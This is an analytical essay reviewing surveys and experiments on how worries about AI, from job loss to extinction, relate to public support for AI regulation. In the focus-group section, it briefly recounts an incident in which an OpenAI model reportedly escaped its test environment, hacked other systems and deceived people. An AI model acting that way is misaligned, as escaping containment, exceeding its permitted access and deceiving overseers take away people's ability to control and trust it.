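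The pollsters used different samples, and Rethink Priorities changed its source of respondents between 2023 and 2025, which could account for some of the rise in worry. Even measures of general unease show different trends. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*, the share of adults more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has been between 50% and 52% in every survey since.

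Differences by age are also evidence against this view. In early 2025, Rethink Priorities found that older adults, especially those over 65, agreed more with all the statements about risk. But in YouGov's 2023 poll, people over 65 were half as likely as people under 30 to be concerned about AI ending humanity. If a general worry rose with age, older people should have been more concerned about that too.

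Factor analysis can test this more directly by estimating how many underlying traits are needed to explain the correlations among a set of answers. If one trait were enough, a person's general level of worry would account for all the links between their answers about jobs, privacy and extinction. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, used this method and found that ratings of existential and immediate risks belonged to different factors. Answers about catastrophe were more closely linked to each other than to answers about harms such as bias and misinformation.

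This counts against the simplest version of the general-worry view, that there is only one trait to measure. It doesn't rule out a looser version, in which two factors correlate strongly because a general worry lies behind both. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) also describes clusters of worries. When registered voters in the United States rated 18 scenarios, their views of AI cyberattacks and of a collapse in reliable information clustered with their views of economic harms such as a financial meltdown. Voters considered existential scenarios much less likely than economic or ethical ones, but more damaging if they happened.

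In the University of Zurich press release *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says people are much more worried about present risks than future catastrophes. He and Hoes found that people rated present harms as more likely, and AI as more capable of causing them, but rated the impact of both kinds about equally. Like topline poll results, these averages don't show whether the same people gave high ratings to both kinds of risk.

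### What headlines about extinction do to other worries

Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to test whether warnings about extinction distract people from harms that AI causes now. If one general worry lies behind all the others, these warnings should instead increase concern about current harms, because anything that raises the general worry should raise concern about every risk.

Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. In each, one group read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks from AI, another read about immediate risks, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*.

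Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and what impact they would have. The table gives the effect of the existential headlines, in points on each scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many, some will look true by chance. The table therefore marks only the effects that remained statistically significant after they corrected for this.

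| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 (significant) | not reported | +0.25 (significant) |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 10) | not reported | not reported | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 (significant) | not reported | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 10) | not reported | not reported | +0.14 |
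| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made AI look more capable of catastrophe, but they didn't reliably reduce concern about present harms. The only result that suggests distraction is a 0.42-point fall in perceived impact, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. The larger June experiment found a small rise instead. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts these findings as evidence against a simple distraction effect in individuals. It leaves open whether talk of extinction diverts funding, expertise or regulators' attention.

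In February, reading about extinction also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause *immediate* harm (third row), by nearly two-thirds as much as it raised ratings for existential harm. This fits the general-worry view, since one would expect it if the headlines had made people uneasy about AI in general. But the effect was smaller in June and was not statistically significant after the correction, so the evidence for it is modest.

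Another possible cause, besides unease, is that a story about AI wiping out humanity makes AI seem powerful, and a powerful system seems more capable of anything, including spreading misinformation. If that were the whole explanation, the headlines should also have made AI seem more capable of doing good, which a general worry should not do. The control group read no headlines, so some of the effect could also come from reading any five alarming stories about AI.

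Hoes and Gilardi measured how people judge risks, which isn't the same as whether they want regulation. A headline can make someone more convinced that AI is dangerous without making them more interested in a law about it. Hoes and Gilardi also asked about support for AI governance in May, but their article doesn't report the result.

### Worries that overlap can still lead to different policies

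People who worry about burglary probably worry about house fires too, but they buy locks because of the first worry and smoke alarms because of the second. Even if the two worries were strongly correlated, the difference would still matter to someone who sells locks. Similarly, a person who is anxious about AI in general might want job protections mainly because they fear for jobs, and a ban on superhuman AI mainly because they fear extinction. A study that measures only agreement with a statement as broad as "AI should be regulated" could miss this difference.

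*The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) offers a small example from a December 2025 British survey of 2,911 adults, who chose between positions on six issues, including AI regulation, copyright, children's access and sharing health records with technology companies. Respondents from ethnic minorities were nearly twice as likely as White respondents to be excited about AI, and they were 10 to 14 points more permissive on five of the six issues. On health records, however, they were slightly more protective. If general worry decided all these views, a group that worries less should have been more permissive on health records too. Something specific to health data, perhaps past experience of how institutions have used it, must also matter.

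Stone's survey also includes people who want rules without being especially worried. It sorts the public into six groups by their attitudes to AI. One group, which Stone calls the Hopeful Regulators, strongly favours regulation even though it is almost evenly split between people who are more excited about AI (42%) and people who are more concerned (46%). In the most worried group, about a fifth of the public, 97% are more concerned than excited and 96% want stronger laws. That level of support is only 11 points higher than among the public as a whole (85%).

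To test whether specific worries matter, a survey would need several questions about each worry and several about different policies. Researchers could use factor analysis to estimate each person's general worry, then check whether fear for jobs still predicts support for job protections among people with the same level of general worry. If so, fear for jobs would matter separately from general worry. The general-worry view would better explain support for that policy if fear for jobs added no predictive power and general worry accounted for most of the explained variance in support.

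That result still wouldn't show where the general worry came from. A designer who loses work to an image generator may come to resent AI in general and give gloomy answers about deepfakes, privacy and extinction too. In a survey, she would seem to have a high general worry and no extra fear about jobs, although losing work started the worry. Interviewing the same people several times could distinguish her from someone who has always been uneasy about technology, because her fear about jobs would rise before her other worries.

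## Whether the answer depends on the policy asked about

People who like AI and people who fear it may both want safety rules, but those who like it may be less likely to want it slowed or stopped. If so, worry will predict little about who supports regulation in general, and more about who wants AI slowed or stopped. Elsey and Moss found something like this in April 2023, when daily worry and belief in extinction predicted support for a pause more clearly than support for a regulator. The AIMS survey can't be used to test this difference because both of its outcomes were about slowing or banning AI.

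### People who use AI every day

Much of the recent evidence comes from the Public Record, a survey by the AI company Anthropic (2026), which published the first results in June 2026. YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over online in November and December 2025 and weighted the answers to match the population by state, age, gender, education and race.

Anthropic has an interest in the results because it sells AI models and has proposed laws that would require independent safety testing and let the government block dangerous systems. A finding that even AI's heaviest users want the government involved helps the case for those laws, and a finding that they don't want AI slowed suits Anthropic's business. YouGov's fieldwork offers some protection against a skewed sample, but Anthropic decided which results to publish.

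Respondents saw 20 possible harms, marked the ones that concerned them personally and rated how worried they were about each. 64% were at least somewhat worried about job loss, 56% about "cognitive dependency" (people losing the ability to think for themselves) and 52% about misinformation. No other harm worried a majority. A rogue AI destroying civilisation came last, at 27%, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking to AI*. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts.

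Overall, 71% said the government should be involved in the development and regulation of AI. Anthropic compared this with the answers of "integrated users", the roughly 6% of Americans who use AI at least daily both for work and in their personal lives. They worried less about all 20 harms and trusted every institution more, including AI companies. Yet 74% of them wanted the government involved, and their preferences in eight specific policy areas were almost the same as everyone else's. But they were "markedly less inclined" to say that AI development should be slowed or stopped.

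At face value, worry and distrust are associated with wanting AI slowed but not with wanting government involvement. But the question about involvement covered *development* as well as regulation, so a respondent who wanted the government to fund faster AI research could have said yes. Anthropic also describes integrated users as "markedly" less inclined to slow AI without giving the size of the difference, which could be 8 points or 30.

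Integrated users differ from other people in ways that could hide an effect of worry. They are more often young, urban and college-educated. In 2021, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found that city dwellers and people with higher incomes were more likely to want AI regulated. Integrated users also trust the government more, which may make them more willing to involve it. If these traits raised their support for regulation by a few points and their lower worry reduced it by about as much, the result would look like Anthropic's. Their view of a slowdown could come from self-interest, because people who rely on AI every day would lose more if it slowed down.

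Support for slowing AI also depends heavily on how pollsters ask. In February 2026, 63% of adults told the Pew Research Center (2026) that AI was advancing too quickly. The survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025) found just under two-thirds in favour of an immediate pause. But when Anthropic asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, only 27% put slowing development among their top three answers, behind holding companies legally liable for harm (47%) and putting safety before growth (44%). A person can support a pause and still think three other measures would do more good, so a worry might predict support for a pause without predicting whether people put slowing development in their top three.

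### Why large gaps in worry produce small gaps in support

Two other polls show a similar pattern among users. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) reports that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, including 62% of frequent users and 57% of people who love it. Anxiety varied much more with use. Only 26% of frequent users were more anxious than hopeful, compared with 58% of people who rarely or never use AI.

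Navigator Research doesn't give the second group's support for regulation, but it can be estimated from the other figures. Overall, 40% of respondents were more anxious than hopeful, so if the two groups cover everyone, about 56% were frequent users. Support in the second group must then have been about 71% for the average to be 66%. The two groups therefore differed by 32 points in anxiety and by about 9 points in support.

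The Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey of June and July 2026 had similar results. Among people who hadn't used AI in the past month, 54% expected it to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 29% of heavy users, who had used it many times or almost every day. Of the non-users, 71% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, as did 63% of the heavy users.

It is tempting to conclude that worry hardly matters for general regulation. But even a strong link between worry and support among individuals would produce only a small gap between these groups, because each contains both worried and unworried people. If two groups are otherwise alike,

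gap in support between groups = gap in share worried × gap in support between worried and unworried people

In Annenberg's spring survey, about 81% of pessimists said there was too little regulation, compared with about 54% of everyone else, a gap of 27 points. In the summer, non-users and heavy users differed in pessimism by 25 points. Multiplying these two gaps gives an expected difference of about 7 points in support for regulation between non-users and heavy users, and the actual difference was 8. The same calculation gives about 9 points for Navigator's groups, which matches the estimate above. The match is partly luck, since Navigator measured anxiety rather than pessimism, and sampling error alone could move Annenberg's 8-point gap by about 9 points in either direction. But these polls are compatible with a fairly strong link between worry and support for regulation.

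The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring a relationship between individuals from a comparison of groups. Such a comparison can hide a real relationship, as it does here, or suggest one that doesn't exist. Heavy users differ from non-users in age, education and work as well as in their outlook on AI, and any of these could affect their views on regulation.

Annenberg's questions about particular harms raise another difficulty for the claim.

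| June–July 2026 | Non-users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|
| Expect a negative impact on the country | 54% | 29% |
| Expect a negative impact on privacy and data security | 68% | 69% |
| Expect a negative impact on jobs | 58% | 57% |
| Expect a negative impact on the accuracy of online news and information | 57% | 49% |
| Expect a negative impact on children's safety online | 66% | 55% |
| Say the government has done too little to regulate AI | 71% | 63% |

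Heavy users are much less gloomy about AI overall than non-users, but they expect almost as much damage to privacy and jobs. They also expect more benefits. For example, 44% of them thought AI would be good for education, compared with 14% of non-users. The two groups want regulation nearly equally, which supports the view that people want it because of particular everyday harms. It is also evidence against the idea that heavy users want regulation without being worried.

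In Anthropic's survey, by contrast, 54% of people who used AI daily at work worried about job loss, compared with 70% of people who didn't use it at all. The results may differ partly because Anthropic asked about personal worry and Annenberg about expected impact, and someone can expect AI to destroy jobs without personally worrying about it. Annenberg's non-users were also more often unsure, which lowers their percentages, and more of them expected a *very* negative impact on jobs (41% against 26%).

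### When almost everyone agrees

Worry can also seem unimportant when almost everyone supports the policy asked about. Public Citizen (2026), an advocacy group that favours regulation, cites a 2025 Gallup poll in which 97% of Americans agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules. If half of Americans share a worry, such as one about jobs, support can be at most 6 points higher among them than among the rest. The gap would be that large only if everyone who disagreed was unworried, which would put support at 100% among the worried and 94% among the unworried.

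A survey of 1,000 people would include only about 30 who disagreed, so a few respondents who misread the question could noticeably change which worry seemed to matter. The German telephone survey that Cremaschi and colleagues analysed had a milder form of this problem.

Questions that mention a drawback divide people more. In the same poll, Gallup found that 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. At that level, if half the public holds a worry, support could differ by up to 40 points between those who hold it and those who don't. But offering alternatives doesn't always weaken the consensus. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June poll of 1,007 likely voters, conducted for an advocacy group, in which mandatory safety and security standards were more popular than every other option,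 including no regulation.

Lack of disagreement can't explain why integrated users stood out on only one of the two questions in Anthropic's results. With 71% in favour of government involvement, a worry shared by half the public could produce a gap of up to 58 points between people who have the worry and people who don't. For slowing AI, which 27% put in their top three, the limit is 54 points, so worry could make about as much difference on either question.

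### Parties that worry alike and want different rules

Democrats and Republicans have similar worries about AI but different views on regulation, the opposite of users and non-users. In June 2025, 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). In Annenberg's summer survey, 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, but 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said there was too little regulation. By the calculation above, the 5-point gap in pessimism would account for between 1 and 2 points of the 22-point gap on regulation.

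The gap between the parties depends on the question. Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026) even describes a March poll in which slightly more Republicans than Democrats favoured regulating AI.

| Poll | Question | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, summer 2026 | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | 22 points |
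| Navigator Research, October 2026 | Want more regulation | 74% | 61% | 13 points |
| Anthropic, late 2025 | Government should be involved in development and regulation | 79% | 68% | 11 points |
| Gallup, 2025 | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | 88% | 79% | 9 points |
| Axios, on the Vanderbilt poll, March 2026 | Favour regulating AI | 56% | 61% | −5 points |

The largest gap is on the only question where people judge what the government has done so far. Democrats may say "too little" partly because they dislike the administration. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Donald Trump. That was still the smallest partisan gap on any issue in the survey.

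Party could therefore predict support better than any worry does if support is measured with the "too little" question. Party might hardly matter when people are asked whether they favour regulating AI, and worries might then explain more of the variation in support. Neither question names a policy, and wording may not be the only reason the results differ, because most of these polls also had different pollsters and dates.

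### Job fears, experts and age

Fear for jobs is the most common worry in Anthropic's survey, but several comparisons suggest that it has little to do with wanting more regulation. In the most striking one, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares 5,410 American adults surveyed in August 2024 with 1,013 people who work on AI, surveyed between August and October. It drew these experts from the programmes of 21 AI conferences.

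Among the public, 56% were extremely or very concerned about job loss, compared with 25% of experts. But about 60% of the public and 56% of experts were more concerned that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. Experts were slightly more likely to be unsure. Among people with an opinion, about 70% of each group worried more about too little regulation.

The two groups did share other worries. The Pew Research Center's chapter on risks and regulation shows that 66% of the public and 70% of experts were highly concerned about inaccurate information, and 55% of each about biased decisions. Similar shares, 59% of the public and 55% of experts, had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The comparison is therefore evidence against job fears as the main reason for wanting regulation, but it is equally consistent with the main reason being misinformation,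 bias or distrust of companies.

With only two groups, anything they share will seem to explain their agreement. They could also agree for different reasons, with experts worried about faulty systems and the public about layoffs. Comparing the experts with each other might be a better test of whether distrust matters, because 60% of those at universities lacked confidence in companies, compared with 39% of those who worked for companies. If distrust matters, the university experts should also be more worried about weak regulation.

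Age groups show a similar mismatch between worry about jobs and support for regulation. In the Vanderbilt poll, young people were much more worried than people of retirement age about job security, but support for regulating AI was similar, at 56% among adults under 30 and 58% among those 65 and over. In Annenberg's spring survey, people aged 30 to 49 worried most about losing their own job or hours (44%) and were the least likely to say there was too little regulation (57%). Only 8% of those 65 and over worried about their own work, largely because most did not have a job, yet 73% said there was too little regulation.

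As with users and non-users, people who fear for their jobs may still want more regulation than others of the same age. But something else about being older must raise support enough to outweigh any drop from having no job to lose.

Anthropic found that people with postgraduate degrees were nearly 10 points more worried about job loss than people with no more than a high school education. This may weaken an earlier objection to the everyday-harms view, that less educated people worried more about jobs but seemed less keen on regulation. If Anthropic's finding is the better measure of fear, the educated groups that wanted regulation in 2021 are now also more worried about jobs, as the everyday-harms view predicts.

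### Matching worries to rules

If particular worries lead people to want rules that address them, people who worry about privacy should be more likely to support privacy laws, and those who worry about jobs to support worker protection.

Anthropic's survey asked how heavily the government should be involved in eight areas, and the ranking of those areas didn't match the ranking of people's fears very well. People most wanted the government to act on privacy (56%), child safety (52%) and liability for harm (49%). Job loss was the leading fear in every state, but none of these three areas is mainly about work. Fewer than half of people worried about surveillance, the closest of the leading fears to privacy.

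The harms people expect in Annenberg's survey seem to match demand for government action more closely. When asked how AI would affect different areas of life, respondents most often expected harm to privacy and data security (69%), followed by children's safety online (61%) and jobs (58%). Privacy and child safety were also the two areas where Anthropic found the most demand for government action. People may worry more about their jobs but think AI will do more damage to privacy, or they may doubt that the government can do much about jobs.

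Even a perfect match between the rankings wouldn't show that the people with a worry are the ones who want the corresponding rule. Suppose that, in a group of 100 people, 60 fear for their privacy and the other 40 fear for their jobs, while 60 want a privacy law and the other 40 want job protections. The rankings match exactly, but the 60 who want the privacy law could be all 40 people who fear for their jobs and 20 of those who fear for their privacy. The 40 who want job protections would then all be people who fear for their privacy.

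The most common worries can also differ from the most popular policies even when each person's worries predict which policies they support. For example, job loss could be the most common fear and job protection an unpopular policy, perhaps because many people think it would fail, while everyone who does want job protection fears for their job. Researchers can test whether worries predict support only by asking the same people about both. The automation research that Dreksler and colleagues reviewed did this, but there seems to be no comparable published result for privacy or misinformation.

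Data centres are a rougher test because people might oppose them for different reasons. Those with a general fear of AI might want to limit AI companies' computing power, while others might object to local effects such as electricity demand. In Annenberg's summer survey, the pattern of opposition across groups was closer to that of worry about the environment than to that of pessimism about AI.

| June–July 2026 | Expect a negative impact on the country | Expect a negative impact on the environment | Oppose new data centres in their area |
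|---|---|---|---|
| Non-users | 54% | 54% | 64% |
| Heavy users | 29% | 46% | 60% |
| Democrats | 41% | 58% | 69% |
| Republicans | 36% | 37% | 54% |
| Aged 18–29 | 47% | 67% | 70% |
| Aged 65 and over | 30% | 35% | 57% |

Heavy users are far less pessimistic than non-users but oppose data centres nearly as often. Democrats are only slightly more pessimistic than Republicans, but they are much more likely to oppose data centres and much more worried about the environment. Expectations about household utility costs, which Annenberg measured in the spring, follow a similar pattern. People may therefore oppose data centres, which AI companies need in order to grow, for reasons that have little to do with fearing AI itself. However, these comparisons involve overlapping groups, and Democrats might oppose data centres because party leaders do.

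The change over time supports the same conclusion. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* reports that opposition rose by 12 points in about four months, to 61%, while views on regulation stayed about the same. Pessimism about AI also stayed about the same, so it can't explain the rise. A different mix of respondents can't explain it either, because opposition grew by 12.5 points among the 1,241 people who answered both times. Worry about electricity bills or the environment might explain it, but Annenberg asked about bills only in the spring and the environment only in the summer, so the surveys can't show whether either worry grew.

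## Whether raising one worry changes support for regulation

An experiment can test whether raising a worry changes support for AI regulation. Researchers randomly assign some people to read a message about a worry such as job losses, and others to read nothing. With enough people, the two groups will start out very similar in age, party, temperament and every other trait, including those nobody measured. If the group that read the message then supports a law more than the other group does, by more than chance would normally produce, the message probably caused the difference.

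Surveying the same people before and after they hear a message gives less convincing evidence. Kestin and Soares (2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*) gave 89 people identical surveys before and after a talk at Harvard University about the risk of extinction from AI. The attendees' estimates of the risk rose, but they had chosen to attend, and there was no comparison group. Some may have changed their minds, while others may have given the answer they thought was expected. The surveys didn't ask about regulation.

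Even a perfect experiment doesn't show where people's existing support came from. Suppose that in a town of 100 people, 80 worry about jobs and 30 worry about extinction, and that each worry makes a person 40 percentage points more likely to want an AI law. Worry about jobs then accounts for 32 points of the town's support, and worry about extinction for 12. Now suppose an experimenter tests a message about each worry, and each message persuades half of the people who don't already have that worry. The jobs message persuades 10 people and raises support by 4 points, while the extinction message persuades 35 and raises it by 14. A campaign would gain more new support by talking about extinction, even though worry about jobs produced far more of the existing support.

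### Messages about jobs

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues tested messages about jobs on 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. About 70% read a statement about automation and AI by an invented politician, and the rest read nothing. In the pessimistic statement, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic one, he or she predicted new jobs and higher productivity, and promised to promote the technology. A balanced statement combined the two.

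Participants then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, gave their reasons, and chose whether to sign one of three petitions on Change.org. The table shows how each statement changed their answers, in percentage points, compared with reading nothing.

| Answer | Pessimistic statement | Balanced statement | Optimistic statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians should intervene | +6.7 | +4.0 | −2.6 |
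| Mentioned job losses as a reason | +12.1 | +5.5 | −2.9 |
| Willing to sign a petition | no significant change | −3.5 | −3.0 |

Among people who read nothing, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. Reading the pessimistic statement raised that share to about 71%, which means it persuaded roughly one in five of those who would otherwise have said no. This is good evidence that talking about job losses can raise support for government action.

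It is weaker evidence that *fear* for jobs raises support for *regulation*. The pessimistic statement also promised policies to protect workers, and some readers may have liked the promise without becoming more afraid. "Intervene" could also mean measures other than regulation, such as subsidies for AI.

Participants also chose the policies they favoured from a list of nine, which included stronger regulation of AI and social media. Battiston and colleagues combined this option with breaking up big technology companies. All three statements raised support for these constraints slightly and by similar amounts, and the results were close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. The optimistic statement had the same effect as the others, which suggests that fear for jobs did not cause the increase. Reading anything about AI may have led people to choose more policies. However, support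 for taxing firms that use robots was significantly higher among readers of the pessimistic statement than among readers of the optimistic one. Fear for jobs may therefore affect support for policies aimed at jobs more than support for AI rules in general.

The statements didn't significantly change how likely people thought they were to lose their own job. Battiston and colleagues conclude that people were responding to what AI might do to society rather than to them personally. If so, surveys that measure only people's worry about their own jobs could miss much of the link between worry about jobs and support for regulation.

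The effects may not last. Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again a couple of months later and found no significant differences between the groups, on intervention or on any particular policy. Much had happened in between, including an American presidential election and the fall of the German government. The smaller sample also made the test less sensitive. If each group shrank in proportion, a comparison between readers of the pessimistic statement and people who read nothing would be uncertain by about 5 points in either direction, so it could easily have missed an effect that had faded from 6.7 points to 3.

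Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, asked about regulation more directly. They gave some people news about how technology would affect routine, repetitive work, gave others news about white-collar work, and gave a placebo group neither. They expected the news to raise support for AI regulation, especially among people whose own type of job it described. The news made only a modest difference on average, but people who knew more about technology responded strongly in the expected direction.

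Knowing about technology may help people see that a forecast about AI applies to them. But Heinrich and Witko could randomise only the news, not what people already knew. People who know a lot about technology may also be better educated or read more carefully, and either could explain why the news affected them more.

Battiston and colleagues found no significant difference in the effects of their statements between people with more and less knowledge of AI. However, their question about how chatbots work was a poor test of knowledge. Only 24% of the people who read no statement answered it correctly, although random guessing among its three options would have produced about 33%, so their result does little to contradict Heinrich and Witko's.

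Showing people that AI can do their own job may change their support for regulation more than telling them about jobs in general. Battiston and colleagues describe an experiment by Anelli and colleagues, who showed workers videos of an AI model performing the most frequent core task of their occupation. The videos affected support for AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not for ordinary redistribution. This is some evidence that a specific worry is linked to support for policies that address it.

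Written forecasts may be too weak to create much personal worry. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 experiment in which participants read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060. A control group received no date. People didn't worry much about losing their jobs even when the date was close. The researchers also asked about limits on automation, but because the forecasts barely changed people's worry, the experiment can't show much about how worry affects support for regulation.

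Concern for other workers could still affect policy views. AI may help some firms grow even as they lay off staff. *Artificial Intelligence May Let Firms Struggle or Thrive* reports two linked experiments by Heinrich, Archer and Witko on how such changes affect opinion. According to the paper's full title, the fate of workers shapes policy views. This fits Battiston and colleagues' finding that a message can raise support without making people fear for their own jobs.

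### Messages about catastrophe

Messages about catastrophe can also raise support for regulation. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, by Johanna, summarises an experiment for a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). In it, 1,200 Americans were randomly assigned to a control group or to one of three groups that each read a different article. All three articles explained that future AI might cause a catastrophe, either through human misuse or by escaping human control. One focused on the dangers, another emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

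The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. Of the people who read it, 9% rated the existential risk from AI as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. The hopeful article had the smallest effect on perceived risk.

Participants then answered two policy questions modelled on Rethink Priorities' 2023 survey:

- **An FDA-style regulator.** All three articles raised support significantly above the control group's. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the articles could have been due to chance.
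- **A six-month pause.** The frightening article raised support the most. People who felt more fear while reading were more supportive, and people who felt more hope were less so.

The results for the pause fit the extinction view well. The results for the regulator look less consistent with Elsey and Moss's survey, which found no robust link between belief in extinction and support for a regulator. The two results are compatible if the articles persuaded people in some way other than making extinction seem more likely.

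One such way is to make regulation seem useful. Johanna found that people who thought regulation would work supported it more, and suggested that this partly explains why the hopeful article did so well. The AIMS survey's results on governments' power to regulate AI were consistent with this.

These explanations are less certain than the effects, because the experiment randomly assigned articles, not feelings or beliefs about regulation. People who already wanted a pause may have found the frightening article more frightening. The experiment also used only one article for each tone, so a difference between two articles could come from some detail other than tone. Johanna also advises caution, having tested many things without firm hypotheses.

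The experiment didn't include an article about everyday harms, so it can't show that reading about catastrophe raises support for regulation more than reading about jobs or privacy does. An article about deepfakes might have raised support for a regulator just as much. Hoes and Gilardi compared headlines about both kinds of danger but didn't report their effect on support for regulation. No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to messages about extinction or everyday harms and reported how much each group supported a particular AI law.

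Comparing results across experiments doesn't fill this gap. Battiston and colleagues used a politician's statement in three countries and asked about intervention, while Johanna used articles in one country and asked about a regulator and a pause. Any of these choices could explain a difference in effect size.

Focus groups offer some evidence that people can want AI rules without being persuaded by warnings of catastrophe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, held in late July and August 2026, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message.

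The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Yet participants supported all six policies in the script whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems, mandatory reports of worrying incidents and a "kill switch" for emergencies.

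In August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks now seemed plausible to them rather than scaremongering. But participants in July had supported the policies without this extra fear, so their support can't have depended on it.

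The July result seems to favour the everyday-harms view, but it doesn't isolate the effect of worrying about those harms. The script was meant to begin with current problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, and everyone heard the whole script. Worry about those problems could have produced the support, or the policies may just have sounded sensible. The Hugging Face story may not explain all of the change between July and August, because participants weren't randomly assigned to the scripts and the August version also replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanising.

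After hearing about the dangers, conservatives in the groups were more receptive to specific measures than to "more regulation", because they distrusted bureaucracy. An experiment that measured only support for "more regulation" could therefore find that a message failed to persuade conservatives who would have welcomed mandatory safety tests. Some liberals worried that companies would ignore the rules or that government would enforce them badly.

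### Which messages people say would make them act

The Seismic Foundation, which argues that campaigns should talk about everyday harms, compared messages about those harms with messages about catastrophic risks. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports the foundation's survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. The survey tested 18 messages, three each about jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. The foundation wanted to learn which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative.

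The survey used best–worst choice, also called maximum difference scaling. Each person answered 15 questions. Every question showed four of the 18 messages, picked at random, and the person chose the most and the least compelling. On average, each person saw each message 15 × 4 / 18 = 3.3 times, so the whole sample saw it about 3,500 times. A simple way to score a message is

score = (times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) / times shown

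If people chose a message as best 1,200 times and as worst 500 times out of 3,500, its score would be 0.2. The method stops people from rating every message highly, as they often do when they judge messages one at a time.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk ranked last or second to last of the six themes in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. This fits YouGov's finding that young adults were the most concerned about AI ending humanity.

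The ranking doesn't show that messages about extinction fail. Respondents pick one best and one worst message in each question, so some messages must score below average even if all of them work. Suppose 10% of people would sign a petition without hearing any message, 30% after hearing about jobs, and 25% after hearing about extinction. The extinction message would more than double the share of people who sign, but it could still rank last.

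Theme averages can also depend on a single message. Mental health scored badly mainly because of one message about a chatbot therapist that made someone doubt what was real. Without it, the theme's average would have been about zero, because people chose the other two messages as best about as often as worst. Each theme had only three messages, so different wording might have improved the score for existential risk too, although Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that the theme mattered more than how they presented it.

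Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about existential risk, even though both concern mass death, so the scale of the harm can't be what put people off. Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction from AI is too abstract because nobody has experienced anything like it. They also argue that people avoid reminders of death, and that they find rapid progress in AI hard to imagine because they struggle to grasp exponential growth. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies affect how people respond to messages about AI.

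Johanna's experiment is evidence against the strongest version of this argument, that most people dismiss talk of extinction. Even the frightening article raised both perceived risk and support for a regulator. But readers found it less credible than the other articles, which weakened its effect on perceived risk, so bleak messages may still provoke some resistance.

People may not act for the reasons they say they would. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, the pessimistic statement about jobs made people more likely to want intervention but no more willing to sign a petition. Almost 43% of all participants said they would sign one, but only about 3% did. Seismic's own focus groups suggest why worry about jobs might not lead to action. Participants cared a lot about jobs, but often saw retraining or protecting their position as their own responsibility and rarely connected the risk with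 politics.

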